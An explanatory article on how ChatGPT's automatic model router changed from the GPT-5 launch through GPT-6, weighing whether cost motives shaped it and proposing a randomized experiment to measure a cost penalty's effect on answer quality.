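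The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the switching system had broken down for part of launch day and that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance and that many people blamed the router. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model.

OpenAI soon let users select a mode themselves or leave the choice to the router, and it brought back GPT-4o, an older model, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Smarter, More Conversational ChatGPT 5.1* (2025) reported that automatic routing continued with GPT-5.1 in November.

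The router also served a safety purpose by sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending these conversations to the fast model instead, having updated it and judged that it handled them as well as the reasoning models did.

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing users of its free plan and low-priced Go plan to reasoning models. These users would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they asked for more reasoning. The Decoder reported that Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, and an OpenAI help page shows that in mid-2026 they could still choose automatic switching between the fast and reasoning models.

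The distinction between the two models then began to disappear. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that one model would handle both quick answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, who could use a slider to set how much the model thought. ChatGPT could still raise the level from Instant to Medium automatically, according to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats*.

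By the end of October 2026, ChatGPT users made most choices about model and thinking level themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers every level on the slider from Instant to Extra High, and users on the free and Go plans press a Think button for harder questions. ChatGPT Business still has a setting for automatic extra thinking. ChatGPT also still switches models automatically at some usage limits. For example, it moves subscribers to the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 at Medium when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro.

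### What is known about OpenAI's motives

Observers suspected early on that OpenAI was using the router to save money. In March 2026, The Decoder wrote that the router's opacity had fuelled suspicion that it quietly sent expensive requests to cheaper models. When OpenAI removed automatic routing for free users, Gizmodo ran the headline "OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs". OpenAI told WIRED it made the change because feedback showed that these users preferred the standard chat experience.

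The cost explanation is plausible, because reasoning models use more computation per answer and OpenAI removed the feature for the users who bring in the least subscription revenue. But these facts do not establish a motive, and some of the evidence does not fit the idea of a router built to favour cheap models. The Decoder reported figures from Altman showing that use of reasoning models rose after the launch from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, so the router was sending many people to a more expensive model than they had used before. If cost was behind the December decision, OpenAI saved money by turning the router off.

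Users' preference for speed could also lead a router to favour cheap models, even without a cost penalty. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time at two settings because, according to its release notes, users preferred faster responses. A router trained on user preferences could similarly choose the fast model more often. That would also lower the company's costs, so an outsider could not tell from the router's choices whether its reward included a cost penalty.

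### Why services rarely isolate the penalty

Outsiders can rarely change a commercial router's cost weight while keeping everything else fixed, and companies seldom publish how they train their routers. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the architecture and training methods of OpenAI's router as undisclosed. Some commercial routers may have no cost penalty. Wang and colleagues report that OpenRouter's automatic router picks the models its users have called most often for similar tasks in the past week, and that vLLM's router considers only accuracy.

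Services also change several things at once. GPT-5 arrived with new models, a new router and new usage limits, and the router broke on the first day, so complaints from that week could be about any of these. Comparing user satisfaction before and after the launch would not separate their effects. A service's records also usually don't include the answers that other models would have given.

A company could test whether a cost penalty lowers answer quality by randomly assigning users to two routers with the same models, one trained with the penalty and one without. Graders would then score a sample of answers without knowing which router had produced them. No company seems to have published such an experiment. If 90% of answers were right without the penalty, about 15,000 graded answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point. A large service would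 have enough traffic, since ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in August 2026. Grading would be harder to arrange, because user ratings are easy to collect but also reflect speed and tone, so they couldn't replace the graders' scores.
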